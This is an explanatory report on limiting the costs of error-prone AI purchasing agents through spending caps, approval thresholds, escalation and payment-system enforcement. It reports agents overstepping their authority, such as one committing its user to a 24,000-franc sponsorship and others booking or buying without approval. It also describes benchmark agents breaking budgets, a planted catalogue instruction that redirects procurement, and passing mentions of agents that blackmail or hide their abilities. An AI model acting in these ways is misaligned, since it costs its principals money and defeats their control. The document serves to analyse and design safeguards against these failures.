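# Spending caps, human approval and escalation rules for error-prone AI agents

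## Unreliable and self-interested agents, and how to count what a safeguard costs

An AI agent is a program that runs on a large language model and acts for someone. It can search websites, send messages, fill in forms, pay for things and agree terms with other people. Economists and lawyers call the person or firm an agent acts for the *principal*. Retailers and card companies now offer this kind of delegation to shoppers. Amazon's assistant Rufus can watch a product's price and buy it once the price reaches a chosen level, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, and American Express has promised to protect eligible cardholders from charges that result from an agent's error. Agents make errors even when they are working on exactly what the principal asked for. A principal can restrict them, but a restriction that prevents mistakes usually also reduces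 the time the agent saves.

In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small technology startup in San Francisco, asked an agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business leaders and policymakers in Davos, Switzerland. While he slept, the agent searched for people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated. It succeeded after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, but it also agreed, against Heyneman's original instructions, that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) just to attend. The fullest account is a New York Times article that The Star ran as *AI agents* (2026). CBS News gives the price of the sponsorship as $30,000.

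Andrew Lee, whose company makes Tasklet, the agent that Heyneman used, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user gives an AI conflicting instructions. That is plausible, since an instruction to get a speaking slot conflicts with an instruction not to spend money if the only available slot costs money. An agent working overnight has nobody to ask which instruction takes priority. Lee also said his company does not recommend using these systems for shopping yet.

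### Three kinds of agent

In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety feature for its coding agent and gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be *overeager*, meaning that it understands the user's goal and works toward it but takes a step the user would not approve, such as using a password it happened to find. It may make an *honest mistake* about what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a private test copy. An attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. Engineers call this *prompt injection*. Or the model may be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own.

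The first two causes look ordinary in Anthropic's examples, which come from an internal log of incidents. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a codebase), and the agent issued a command to delete the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on his own machine. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

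This section distinguishes three kinds of agent that spend money. An *unreliable agent* tries to do what the principal wants but sometimes makes mistakes. An *overeager agent* pursues the principal's task but goes beyond what the principal authorised. A *self-interested agent* pursues its own goal at the principal's expense. Prompt injection can make an unreliable or overeager agent act much like a self-interested one for as long as the planted text affects it, because the agent then spends the principal's money on somebody else's goal.

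In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Katherine Bindley collected several cases from people who use personal agents. One was plain unreliability. Shalini Dinesh, of Austin, had an agent organise her son's thirteenth birthday party, and it merged two invited children with the same first name into one guest. Two other cases, both from Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, were closer to overeagerness. Her agent told her it had gone ahead and booked a restaurant for a night when it knew she had other plans, and she had to have it ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head. It also bought a swimsuit that she says she never approved. The agent normally sends her a link to approve before it charges a card, but this purchase used store credit and went through without approval.

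Self-interest is harder to identify in software because it is unclear that a program wants anything, but the definition above does not require it to. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of personal agents that recommend purchases, treats the agent as a function that turns a user's context into recommendations with prices, without assuming that it has intentions or even a utility function. The paper uses the term *adversarial delegation* for cases where the expected price of what the agent recommends is higher for a user with high inferred wealth than for one with low inferred wealth, though neither asked the agent to shop by willingness to pay. A price gap alone is weak evidence, because richer people may well prefer more expensive things. The evidence is stronger when the gap remains after the user has told the agent to ignore his wealth. The principal pays the higher price whether the gain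 goes to a seller, the developer or nobody in particular.

How often agents of this last kind occur is disputed. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice, though it tests for them before every release. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), published four months later, describes agents that have pursued a goal at their user's expense, in extreme cases through blackmail, and others that have hidden their true abilities to avoid a task. The two accounts can largely be reconciled, because Anthropic was describing the causes of trouble with its own coding agent, while *Teaming Up with AI* covers AI agents in general and gives no rate. Honest mistakes and overeagerness explain nearly all the shopping and booking errors that users report.

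The Davos sponsorship served Heyneman's goal but went beyond what he had authorised, so the agent was overeager. If Lee is right about conflicting instructions, one could equally call the agent unreliable, since it resolved the conflict the wrong way. Neither account gives any sign that the agent stood to gain.

For a single action under review, the cause makes no difference, because a bad purchase is equally bad whether the agent misread the page or meant to make it. Anthropic says that the defence in all four cases is to block the action, and it built an automated reviewer that does so whatever the cause. The cause matters when a safeguard has to work over many actions. An unreliable agent does not choose its errors to fit the safeguard, so its past errors are some guide to what the safeguard will catch next. An agent with a goal of its own may act differently where the safeguard is weak.

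### Why pay and penalties do not cure honest error

The usual worry with human agents is self-interest. As *Teaming Up with AI* explains, an agent works less hard on the principal's project than on his own because he makes the effort and the principal collects the reward. Economists call this *moral hazard*, and their standard remedy is financial incentives. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) divides these into rewards, such as profit sharing and pay for performance, and penalties, such as fines.

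A fine can deter a self-interested agent by making cheating unprofitable. Suppose a human buyer can pocket a $50 kickback by choosing a worse supplier, and the principal catches him one time in four and fines him. Cheating earns him $50 and costs him a quarter of the fine on average, so any fine above $200 makes honesty the better deal, and a buyer who cares about money will switch. Now suppose there is no kickback, and the buyer chooses the worse supplier because he misread the catalogue. He gains nothing from the mistake, so the fine has no gain to offset. He already believes his choice is right, and a larger fine would not help him find the line he misread.

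With people this is a little too quick, because the fear of a fine may make the buyer read the catalogue twice. Incentives can buy care as well as loyalty. But a software agent's care is mostly a matter of design. If a second reading helps, the developer can program one, or the principal can request it, and neither needs to threaten the agent first. (A penalty on the company that sells the agent is a different matter, since companies do respond to money.)

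Kolt objects to incentive design for AI agents partly because they lack the self-interest on which it relies. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programming tells them to maximise. A developer could perhaps build an agent that cares about its own bank balance, but Kolt, following the philosopher Matthew Oliver, points out that making an unreliable agent self-interested would create the very conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve. His more fundamental objection is that incentives "target the wrong problem". They address motivation, as with a chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense, but a customer service agent that misstates a company's policy when it meets an unfamiliar question lacks competence, which a bonus scheme can't supply.

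None of this removes the gap between what the principal wants and what he gets. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave that gap its classic accounting in 1976, under the name *agency costs*: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on binding itself ("bonding"), and the residual loss that remains after both. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the scheme to software that has no interests of its own and find that the residual loss survives. They trace it to three sources:

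- The principal cannot write down everything he wants, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved.
- The agent reads things that the principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page, and acts on information that he would have rejected.
- The principal sees the orders that result, but not the steps that led to them.

Incentive pay "has no purchase" on any of the three, they conclude, which leaves monitoring and constraints on what the agent can do.

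Management scholars had already described the same pattern in people. Hendry (2002), in *The principal's other problems*, reworked the theory of managerial agency by assuming that managers are honest and dutiful but fallible, which he called "honest incompetence". With one exception, he reached essentially the same predictions as the standard theory, and he suggested that effects commonly blamed on self-seeking may come from the agency relationship itself. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the more general claim that competing incentives are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a principal-agent problem, because an agent whose incentives match the principal's exactly can still act on poor information. Hendry's results do not show that the standard remedies carry over to AI agents, because his agents are human managers,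 whom a principal can train, promote and dismiss.

### The four safeguards and their price

Four safeguards do not depend on the agent caring about money. A *spending cap* is a limit the agent cannot exceed, which the principal may set per purchase, per period or per task. Under an *approval threshold*, any purchase above a set value needs a human's approval. A *reversible commitment* is one the principal can undo, for example during a *cooling-off period*, a set time after a deal when one side may withdraw. *Escalation* means the agent hands a decision to a human instead of acting, typically because it is unsure.

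Each safeguard reduces what the principal gains from delegating. Lee, the maker of Heyneman's agent, recommends letting a bot draft as many emails as it likes but requiring it to check with its user before sending any, according to The Star. Had Heyneman followed that advice, he would not have woken to a bill, but the agent could not have negotiated while he slept. Kolt finds the same tension in the law of agency. Principals have only a limited ability to control their agents without undermining the point of delegating to them, and an agent that stops to ask for clarification can create a burden of its own.

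The quantity that captures both sides is the *delegation value*, which is what the principal gains by delegating:

**delegation value = time saved − expected error loss − cost of safeguards**

Time saved is the value of the hours that the principal no longer spends on the task. Expected error loss is the probability of each possible error multiplied by its cost, added up over everything the agent does. The cost of safeguards includes the time a human spends checking, along with less obvious costs such as good purchases that a safeguard blocks or delays and the higher price of a refundable ticket. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, expected error loss is the residual loss, and the cost of safeguards is monitoring and bonding costs combined.

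This example applies the formula to an invented firm, using illustrative figures. The firm's agent makes 1,000 purchases a month, 900 of them at $20, 90 at $300 and 10 at $5,000, for a total of $95,000. Each purchase saves six minutes of work by an employee who costs $60 an hour, which is worth $6. Two per cent of purchases go wrong, and each error loses half the purchase price.

The time saved is then worth 1,000 × $6 = $6,000 a month. The expected error loss is 2% × 50% × $95,000 = $950. Without safeguards, the delegation value is $5,050 a month. The three price classes contribute very unequally to that value.

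| Price | Purchases | Total spent | Time saved | Errors expected | Expected error loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 900 | $18,000 | $5,400 | 18 | $180 | $5,220 |
| $300 | 90 | $27,000 | $540 | 1.8 | $270 | $270 |
| $5,000 | 10 | $50,000 | $60 | 0.2 | $500 | −$440 |
| All | 1,000 | $95,000 | $6,000 | 20 | $950 | $5,050 |

The small purchases account for nine-tenths of the time saved and less than a fifth of the expected loss. Delegating the ten large ones saves the firm an hour in total, worth $60, but exposes it to $500 of expected loss. The firm would do better to make those ten itself, which would leave it at $5,490. A purchase is worth delegating only if its expected loss is less than the $6 of time it saves. Since the expected loss is 1% of the price, the cutoff is a price of $600.

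The $950 is also the most that any set of safeguards could add, raising the delegation value to $6,000. If an employee spent one minute checking each of the 1,000 purchases, the checks would cost $1,000 a month, more than they could save even if they caught every error. Spending a minute on each of the ten largest purchases would cost only $10, against an expected loss of $500.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose a tighter ceiling, based on a result from information security. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss and is usually well below that share. For the invented firm, the ceiling would be about $350 a month. The figure is a useful warning against overspending on safeguards, but it applies only loosely to agents, because the result assumes that each further dollar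 of protection reduces the expected loss by less than the one before, along a smooth curve. Safeguards on an agent come in discrete steps, and some, such as not letting it make ten of the purchases, remove half the expected loss for almost nothing.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate is the same at every price, and that a human who buys for himself makes no errors. All three assumptions are false to some degree.

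Even if errors are independent, losses are close to the $950 average in hardly any month. There is an 82% chance (0.98^10) that none of the ten large purchases goes wrong, and in those months losses average $450. In the other 18% of months, at least one large purchase fails, and each failure costs $2,500.

Losses swing far more widely if errors come in clusters. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent that reads a vendor's catalogue page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and orders at 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. They observe that a clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, while an agent keeps placing them until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent. As an extreme case, suppose that in 2% of months every purchase by the invented firm goes wrong and in the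 other months none does. The expected loss is still $950 a month, but the firm now loses nothing for about four years on average and then $47,500 in a single month.

The same authors suspect that clustering raises the average as well. In their model an agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review, each review costs *c*, and an unreviewed action does expected harm *h*(1 + β*a*), where β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is therefore

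*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*).

When β is zero, the best policy is to review every action if harm exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. The invented firm applies the same rule within each price class, with $6 of time as the cost of review, which is why its dividing line is so sharp. When β is positive and harm is below the cost of review, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*), capped at one. With β at 1.5, the agent should take 78% of its actions alone if harm is three-tenths of the cost of review (the paper rounds this to a third), and only 8% if harm is eight-tenths. The paper presents this as a conceptual model and says nobody has estimated its parameters. Still, the model gives a reason to think $950 is too low for an agent that can repeat its own mistakes.

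The uniform 2% is a guess. The only real-world figure in the reports above is Benning's remark to Mint that her agent works perfectly 90% of the time. That is one user's impression and covers much besides purchases. Taken literally, it would mean an error rate of 10%, which would raise the invented firm's expected loss to $4,750 and leave a delegation value of $1,250. At 12.6% the value would reach zero. A chain of agents could reach that rate even if each agent loses little. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each agent in a chain of five loses 3% of the principal's intent when it passes the task on, the chain loses 14.1% in all. The error rate could also rise or fall with price, because expensive purchases often have more terms to misread, but agents typically ask permission before major actions.

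The calculation assumes a faultless human, but Kyle Wild, a software engineer in Berkeley who uses an agent to pay for parking tickets, told The Star that anyone who has had human employees knows that they make mistakes too. If the firm's own staff went wrong on 1% of purchases, only the difference in errors would count against delegation. The extra loss would be $475, and the highest price at which delegation is worthwhile would double to $1,200. Assuming a faultless human therefore makes the agent look worse than it is, while assuming independence probably makes it look better.

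Losing half the price is a middle value, and actual losses vary widely. Benning's swimsuit would cost her nothing if the shop took it back and the full price if it did not. Heyneman paid about 15% of the sum his agent had promised, and he did get into Davos for it. Some errors have no price. Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, found that his agent had confused chat groups with similar names and posted his bank balances to his company's Slack. Errors may also harm others, as when the procurement agent's orders deprive the rival vendor of sales. The delegation value counts only the principal's gains and losses, so it omits this harm. It also rises when a card company agrees to cover an agent's errors, although the errors are as frequent as before and somebody still pays for them.

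Expected loss also counts every dollar equally, whether the dollars are lost one at a time or all at once. By that measure, Heyneman's $31,000 bill is as bad as 1,550 worthless purchases of $20 each. That might suit a large firm, but for a founder who cannot pay the bill, the size of the worst possible loss matters more than the average.

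## Spending caps: which losses they bound and which they miss

A spending cap limits how much an agent can pay, however badly it misreads a page, so the principal can work out the largest possible loss before delegating. This maximum depends on what counts toward the cap.

| Kind of cap | Largest loss it allows | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | The cap times the number of purchases | Any number of small bad purchases |
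| Per period | The cap, once in every period | A new loss after each reset |
| Total balance | The balance | Bad purchases until the money runs out |
| Permitted sellers or categories | No limit on the amount | Wrong or overpriced goods from a permitted seller |
| Expiry date | No limit before the date, nothing after it | Anything the agent buys in time |

### Many small losses

A per-purchase cap does little on its own to limit the total. Suppose an agent with a $100 cap mistakes a confirmation page for an error message and reorders a $95 item every five minutes through an eight-hour night. It places 96 orders and spends $9,120, and every order is within the cap. The procurement agent that Darapaneni and colleagues describe, which paid 20% too much on forty orders, would cause a less visible loss. If the fair price was $750 and the agent paid $900, a $1,000 cap would let all forty orders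 through, and the firm would lose $6,000. (An agent could also split one large purchase into several to stay under the cap, which matters most if it has interests of its own.)

A per-period cap stops an agent that keeps spending in a loop overnight. But because the cap resets, a monthly limit of $50,000 allows $50,000 on the last day of one month and another $50,000 on the first day of the next. The cap also has to be set somewhat above normal spending, and losses that fit within that margin don't trigger it. Overpaying by 20% on forty orders may add only a few thousand dollars to a $50,000 monthly budget.

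A cap over a shorter period stops a runaway agent sooner. Suppose the hypothetical firm from the previous section lets its agent make only the $20 and $300 purchases, which come to $45,000 a month, or $1,500 a day on average. A daily cap of $2,500 would stop a runaway agent on the first day, though it would also hold up legitimate orders on a busy day. The daily cap alone would still allow $75,000 over a 30-day month, so the firm would want a monthly cap as well.

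Of the five caps, only a total balance, such as the money on a prepaid card, limits the loss permanently, provided that someone has to decide to refill it. If the card tops up automatically, the loss is limited only by the account that funds it.

A list of permitted sellers and an expiry date each prevent certain kinds of loss, though neither limits amounts by itself. The list stops an agent from buying from a fraudulent shop after following a planted link. The expiry date ends a permission that the principal has forgotten, such as an instruction to buy concert tickets if any turn up. Combined with a per-period cap, an expiry date also limits total spending, so a cap of $500 a month that expires after three months allows at most $1,500.

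All five limit what the agent pays but not what it promises. Heyneman's agent promised the sponsorship money but did not pay it, so the organisers would have made the same demand of him even if its card had a $100 cap. Benning's restaurant booking, which carried a no-show fee, was a smaller example of the same problem.

### Errors of amount and errors of choice

Suppose a couple ask an agent to book them a week in Lisbon for "under $3,000", and its card refuses any payment that would take the total above that amount. The right trip costs $2,600.

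Some mistakes are in the amount spent. The agent might book the trip twice, type an extra zero, or read a price in pounds as dollars. The cap blocks these mistakes only if they push the total over $3,000. A second booking would bring the total to $5,200, so the card declines it. But if the agent pays twice for a $60 airport transfer, the second payment goes through because it brings the total to only $2,660.

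The agent can also make a bad choice, such as booking the wrong week, a hotel an hour from the centre, or a fare that the airline will not refund. The $3,000 cap does not prevent these mistakes when the booking costs less than that. If the agent books a $2,400 non-refundable trip for a week when the couple have to work, they lose $2,400.

The cap can even make a bad choice more likely. Suppose the agent finds a non-refundable version of the trip for $2,850 and a refundable one for $3,050. If there is a 10% chance that the couple will need to cancel, the non-refundable trip carries an expected loss of $285, which is more than the extra $200 for the refundable one. The refundable trip is the better choice, but the couple's cap rules it out. Because non-refundable fares are usually cheaper, a tight cap will tend to push an agent toward purchases that can't be undone.

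The couple's cap works as well as it does because it covers the whole task. A cap of $3,000 per purchase would be much weaker, because the flights and hotel are separate purchases and the agent could spend $2,500 on each.

A cap also catches more errors of amount when it is closer to the normal price. An extra zero multiplies a price by ten, so a $1,000 cap catches it only on purchases that should have cost more than $100. It would stop a $300 order that became $3,000 but allow a $20 order that became $200. A principal can catch more of these errors by setting different caps for different sellers, such as $50 an order at the stationery supplier and $1,000 elsewhere.

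### What a cap costs the invented firm

The invented firm's agent makes 900 purchases a month at $20, 90 at $300 and 10 at $5,000. Without safeguards, the delegation value is $5,050. The firm then sets a cap and has an employee make every purchase above it.

With a $1,000 cap, the employee makes the ten large purchases, which were not worth delegating. The firm gives up $60 of saved time and avoids $500 of expected loss, a gain of $440. With a $100 cap, the employee also makes the 90 mid-sized purchases, so the firm gives up $600 of saved time and avoids $770 of expected loss, a gain of $170. Both caps are better than none, but lowering the cap from $1,000 to $100 gives up another $540 of saved time to avoid only $270 more in expected loss.

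An employee who takes over the large purchases removes the agent's errors of choice among them as well as its errors of amount. (A cap that simply blocked the payments would cost more, because the firm would go without the goods.)

Which of the two caps ranks higher depends on how often the agent errs. The table gives the monthly delegation value at three error rates, the highest of which is the 10% that Benning's remark about her own agent implies.

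| Agent's error rate | No cap | $1,000 cap | $100 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5,050 | $5,490 | $5,220 |
| 4% | $4,100 | $5,040 | $5,040 |
| 10% | $1,250 | $3,690 | $4,500 |

The two caps perform equally well at a 4% error rate, because the expected loss on a $300 purchase then equals the $6 of time it saves. Above that rate, the lower cap is better. A firm that does not know its agent's error rate therefore cannot tell which cap is best, but either cap is better than no cap at all three rates.

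If the employee also gets 1% of purchases wrong, compared with 2% for the agent, the gain from the $1,000 cap falls to $190, and the $100 cap leaves the firm $215 worse off than having no cap.

A cap also limits losses in a bad month, which average losses don't show. In the extreme case where every purchase in a month goes wrong, a $1,000 cap reduces the firm's loss from $47,500 to $22,500, and a $100 cap reduces it to $9,000. The $100 cap costs $270 a month more on average than the $1,000 cap, but a firm that could not survive a $22,500 loss might reasonably pay that as insurance.

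### Whether agents keep to a stated budget

Everything so far assumes that the cap is enforced. Many people who delegate only tell the agent its budget, with no payment system to refuse a charge that exceeds it. Several experiments have measured how often language models overspend under these conditions.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI buyers and sellers negotiate the prices of real products. They collected the list prices of 100 electronic devices, vehicles and homes, and had GPT-4o estimate each one's wholesale price. The seller agent knew both prices. The buyer agent knew the list price and its own budget, which it was told not to exceed "under any circumstances". Nine models each played both roles against every model, including themselves, in negotiations of at most 30 rounds over 50 of the products.

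Each pair haggled over each product at five budgets. For a Toyota Camry with a list price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596, the budgets would be $32,394 (20% above list), $26,995 (list), $24,296 (halfway between list and wholesale), $21,596 (wholesale), and $17,277 (20% below wholesale). At the lowest budget, no deal can satisfy both sides, so the buyer should walk away.

The table shows the share of all negotiations in which buyers agreed to pay more than their budget and the share in which sellers agreed to sell below cost.

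| Model | Buyer over budget | Seller below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These rates understate how often buyers broke budgets that constrained them. All the violations came from the three budgets below the list price. At the other two, a buyer could comply by paying the list price. If the five budgets count equally in the average, the rates at the lower three are two-thirds higher, about 5% for o4-mini, nearly 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and just over 10% for GPT-3.5. The last figure may explain why Zhu and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 broke its budget in over 10% of cases when their overall figure is 6.25%. Sellers also broke their limits when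 budgets were low. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of negotiations at one low budget, and o4-mini did so only at the lowest of the five. GPT-4o read the messages and judged whether the buyer had accepted, so some of the violations in all these figures may be its misreadings.

Newer models do much better on a newer test. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues introduced TERMS-Bench in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (May 2026) and ran 13 models through 1,800 price negotiations each, half as buyer and half as seller. Every model faced the same opponent, a fixed computer program. Each model had a *reservation price*, the worst price it could accept, which for a buyer is the same as a cap. In a third of the negotiations, the two sides' reservation prices did not overlap, so no acceptable deal existed.

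The benchmark records a critical violation when a model offers or accepts a price beyond its reservation price, names a price outside the permitted range, or makes an invalid move. Seven models had none, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Gemma-4-31B and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had one each in 1,800 negotiations. The rate was 0.61% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.33% for GLM-5.1, 1.50% for Grok 4.20 and 2.06% (37 negotiations) for Qwen3.6-Plus. These figures cover all three faults, so they are upper bounds on reservation-price violations, and they include offers that the other side rejected. In the 600 negotiations where no acceptable deal existed, only Qwen3.6-Plus closed a deal, and only once.

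Some of the improvement comes from an easier test. TERMS-Bench gives the model structured data, including the gain or loss from accepting the current offer, whereas the buyers in the earlier experiment had to track the budget themselves through a free conversation. GPT-4o-mini, the only model in both studies, went from 0.36% to zero.

Results were much worse in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), where an AI seller bargains with several buyers. Leading models sold below their own cost in up to 38.3% of negotiations. Before training for the task, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model sold below cost 7.5% of the time. Afterwards it did so in none of 256 negotiations, though that is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Its share of completed deals fell only from 73.7% to 70.7%.

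*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models on a position limit, which restricts how much of an asset an agent may hold, in three "intent settings". In the first, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the limit in 2% of the runs in which they acted, GPT-5.4-mini in 92% and Qwen2.5-7B in 94%. In the second, none of the eight broke it. Because GPT-5.4-mini went from 92% to zero when the setting changed, a principal has little reason to assume that a good score on one benchmark will carry over to his own purchases.

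A price limit protects the principal only from prices beyond the limit, and an agent that respects it can still miss good deals or accept bad ones. GPT-4o-mini never broke a limit in TERMS-Bench, but it closed only 52% of the deals available to it. It captured 19% of the available surplus, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take. A trivial program that conceded 30% of the remaining distance each time captured 39%, and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent was a merchant that had to consider resale values, delivery costs and overheads, and about a third of the deals GPT-4o-mini closed lost money.

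### How a cap becomes the price

When prices are negotiable, a cap can raise what the principal pays if the agent reveals it. Suppose a small tour operator advertises the couple's week in Lisbon at $2,600 and would still profit at $2,000. He doesn't know how much the couple would pay, so he risks losing the sale if he asks for $2,950. If the agent mentions that it has $3,000 to spend, he can safely ask for $2,950, and the card will approve the payment.

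Zhu and colleagues found that when the budget was 20% above the list price, four of the nine models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models) sometimes paid more than the list price. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not. In the transcripts the researchers examined, the overpayment often began when the seller asked early on for the buyer's budget. Many buyers disclosed it. The seller then set its offers at that figure, even when it was above the list price, and the buyer accepted without objection.

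The researchers call this a breach of instructions and say they had told buyers not to reveal the budget unless necessary. But the full prompt in their appendix only forbids the buyer to reveal its "internal thoughts or strategy", so it is unclear how plainly the agents disobeyed. A principal who says nothing about confidentiality should probably expect his agent to answer the question.

A generous budget can cost the principal money even if the seller never learns of it. As budgets rose, buyers settled sooner, often taking the first offer within budget, and their average discount shrank by almost nine percentage points between the lowest and highest budgets. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a buyer whose budget is below the list price can only close a deal at a discount. The buyers' reluctance to keep bargaining once an offer fit the budget is more worrying, because an agent that treats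 the cap as its goal has no reason to push the price lower.

A weaker agent also pays more within the same cap. In 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models paid 1% to about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 to the same seller. If the invented firm's agent paid 2% too much on everything it bought, the firm would lose $1,900 a month, twice its expected loss from errors, without triggering any cap.

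The experiments also suggest two remedies. One is to set the cap at the list price where there is one, since no buyer with that budget paid more than the list price. The other is to keep the real limit from the agent so that it cannot disclose it, for example by telling it to aim for $2,400 when the card allows $3,000. The target should not be unrealistically low, however, because buyers in the experiments broke their budgets most often when those were tight, and weak models with low budgets were the most likely to haggle to the thirtieth round without agreeing or walking away.

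### Overruns in the agent's running costs

Endless haggling also costs money, since whoever runs the agent usually pays the model's provider for every call, according to the amount of text. A cap on purchases does not limit this bill. Khan's catalogue *Token Budgets* (June 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases in which agents ran over budget. All of them concern computing costs, not goods or services that an agent bought.

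The cases come from public bug reports for 21 open-source projects between 2023 and April 2026. The largest loss a single user reported was about $2,150, and another user lost $235 in four days. For the invented firm, a $2,150 loss would cancel the value of the time saved on 358 purchases. Khan looked for projects where people had complained about costs, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur in independent projects but not how common they are. Besides the 63 cases, he lists 47 other entries, mostly requests for missing budget controls or developers' admissions that none existed. The most common pattern in the combined list is an agent that keeps retrying a failing step, though a second reader agreed only moderately with how he sorted the entries.

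These budgets failed for reasons that also apply to purchases. Some developers limited the number of calls an agent could make, but calls vary in price, and in Khan's tests spending under such limits reached as much as 1,395% of the intended budget. A limit of ten purchases a day has the same defect. Other tools counted dollars but added up the cost after each call, so the call that exceeded the budget had already gone through.

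The last problem arises when several agents share a budget. If $1,000 is left and two agents check the balance at the same moment, each may approve an $800 purchase, and together they spend $1,600. Khan reproduced this with agents that shared a budget for model calls. They overspent in all 30 runs, but never when the program let only one agent at a time check and update the balance. A system can also set aside the estimated cost before each call. Estimates have to be high to be safe, however, and Khan's default method reserves four to six times what the call turns out to cost, so an agent may have to stop with much of its budget unspent.

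## Where a spending limit is enforced

The figures for the invented firm are based on a $1,000 cap that stops every purchase above $1,000. Whether a cap does this depends on where the firm enforces it. The firm can write the limit into the agent's instructions, program the software around the agent to check each purchase, or set the limit in the payment system so that a charge above it fails.

### A limit in the agent's instructions

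An instruction such as "never spend more than $1,000" reaches the language model as text, along with everything else the agent reads, including web pages and sellers' messages. The model chooses its next step based on all of this text, and no separate program compares the price with the limit. The instruction makes overspending less likely, but a model that has lost track of it can still pay. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists losing track over long contexts among the common faults of language models, along with sensitivity to small changes in wording. The buyer agents that broke their budgets showed that an instruction alone does not enforce a limit.

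If the agent forgets the limit at random, the invented firm loses little. Suppose the agent overlooks the $1,000 cap on one large purchase in twenty, so that on average one gets past the cap every two months. Each one costs the firm $44 net ($50 of expected loss less $6 of time saved), so the lapses reduce the delegation value of $5,490 by $22 a month.

But the lapses may well coincide with the agent's other errors, because planted text or a garbled conversation that makes an agent get every purchase wrong may also make it disregard its limit. In the extreme case, all the errors fall in 2% of months and the limit fails in exactly those months. The limit then avoids none of the $500 expected loss on large purchases, yet the firm still pays an employee to make those purchases in all the other months. The delegation value is $4,991, slightly less than the $5,050 with no cap.

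### A limit in software or in the payment system

A language model only produces text. A program around it, which engineers call the *harness*, turns that text into clicks, messages and payments. A developer can add a check to the harness that blocks, for example, a $1,400 payment when the limit is $1,000. The check gives the same result whatever the model has read. It can also use details that a bank never receives, such as the delivery date. But it covers only the ways of buying that the developer thought of, and if it runs on the same computer as the agent, an attacker who takes over that computer may be able to switch it off.

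A spending limit enforced by the card issuer or wallet provider doesn't depend on the agent's computer. But the issuer typically learns little more than the amount, the seller and the seller's line of business, so it can't detect, for example, that the agent booked a trip to Lisbon for the wrong week.

| Where the limit sits | What applies it | What it can take into account | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
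| Instructions | The model | Anything the principal can put into words | Overspending by a model that forgets or misreads |
| Software around the agent | Code run by the principal or developer | Amount, seller, basket, dates | Purchases by a route the code does not cover |
| Payment system | The issuer or wallet provider | Usually amount, seller, type of business | Promises, other means of payment, wrong goods at an allowed price |

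Enforcement also removes discretion. The couple with a $3,000 limit would have been better off with the refundable trip at $3,050. An agent that only knew their limit might have bought it or asked them, but a card capped at $3,000 would have declined the charge. They could give the agent a limit of $3,000 and set the card's limit at $3,200, which leaves room for a small overrun for a good reason.

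### One purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to let shops and payment companies check more than the amount. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. The *shopping agent* finds the goods and buys them from the *merchant*. A *credential provider* supplies the user's payment details, and a *merchant payment processor* handles the charge for the merchant. The *trusted surface* is a screen that shows the user what they are about to authorise and collects their consent. One company may fill several roles. A language model may run any role except the trusted surface, but each role's checks must run in ordinary code.

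The user authorises the agent by signing *mandates*, digital documents that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. The *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy, and the *payment mandate* covers what it may pay. An *open* mandate lists constraints that a purchase must meet, and a *closed* mandate authorises one particular basket.

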